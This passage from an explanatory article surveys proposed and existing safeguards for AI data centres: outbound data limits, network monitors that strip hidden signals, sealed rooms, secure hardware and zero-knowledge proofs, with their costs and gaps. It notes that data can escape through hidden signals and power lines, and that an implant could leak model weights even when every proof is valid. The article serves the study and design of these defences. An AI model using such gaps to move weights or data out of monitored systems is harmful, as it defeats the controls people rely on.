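Many of the individual parts are already in use or have working prototypes, but no data centre runs any of the three designs.

| Measure | What exists | What is only designed | Cost or time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | Anthropic's preliminary controls | The enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues describe | Labs should be able to switch to full protection within six months of deciding to |
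| Cankaya's monitors | Commercial network monitors; a research device that removes hidden signals from traffic | Small monitors with fixed circuits; the sealed room | Target of under 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, ideally under 1%; installation in weeks or months |
| The Oxford-led design | Attestation and confidential computing in commercial chips | The combined system and the neutral data centre | "Within a few years", given serious effort |
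| FlexHEG | Commercial security modules; open designs such as Caliptra | A processor and enclosure that rivals both trust | Duplicate processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% |

Most of these figures are goals or illustrations. Cankaya's percentages, for example, are what politicians and companies might accept, not an estimate of the equipment's cost. The six-month figure for enclaves also depends on a lab having already spent years preparing the buildings and hardware.

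Several of the existing parts work at scale, which is encouraging. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and record traffic on its Frankfurt trading network, according to Cankaya. But those devices don't have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building. The most advanced device for removing hidden signals is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need purpose-built circuits that nobody has made yet. Manufacturers make filters that stop data from leaving through power lines, but only in small numbers and mostly by hand.

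Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, a lab can prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, so no foreign computer would have to read the weights. One published system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one short calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model. That is very slow, but inspectors need to check only a sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips set aside in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. But a proof doesn't show that the server did nothing else, so an implant could still leak weights even if every proof were valid.

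Cankaya's draft leaves some practical problems unsolved, including how to install the monitors securely and how to supply them with electricity, since a power cable can also carry a signal.
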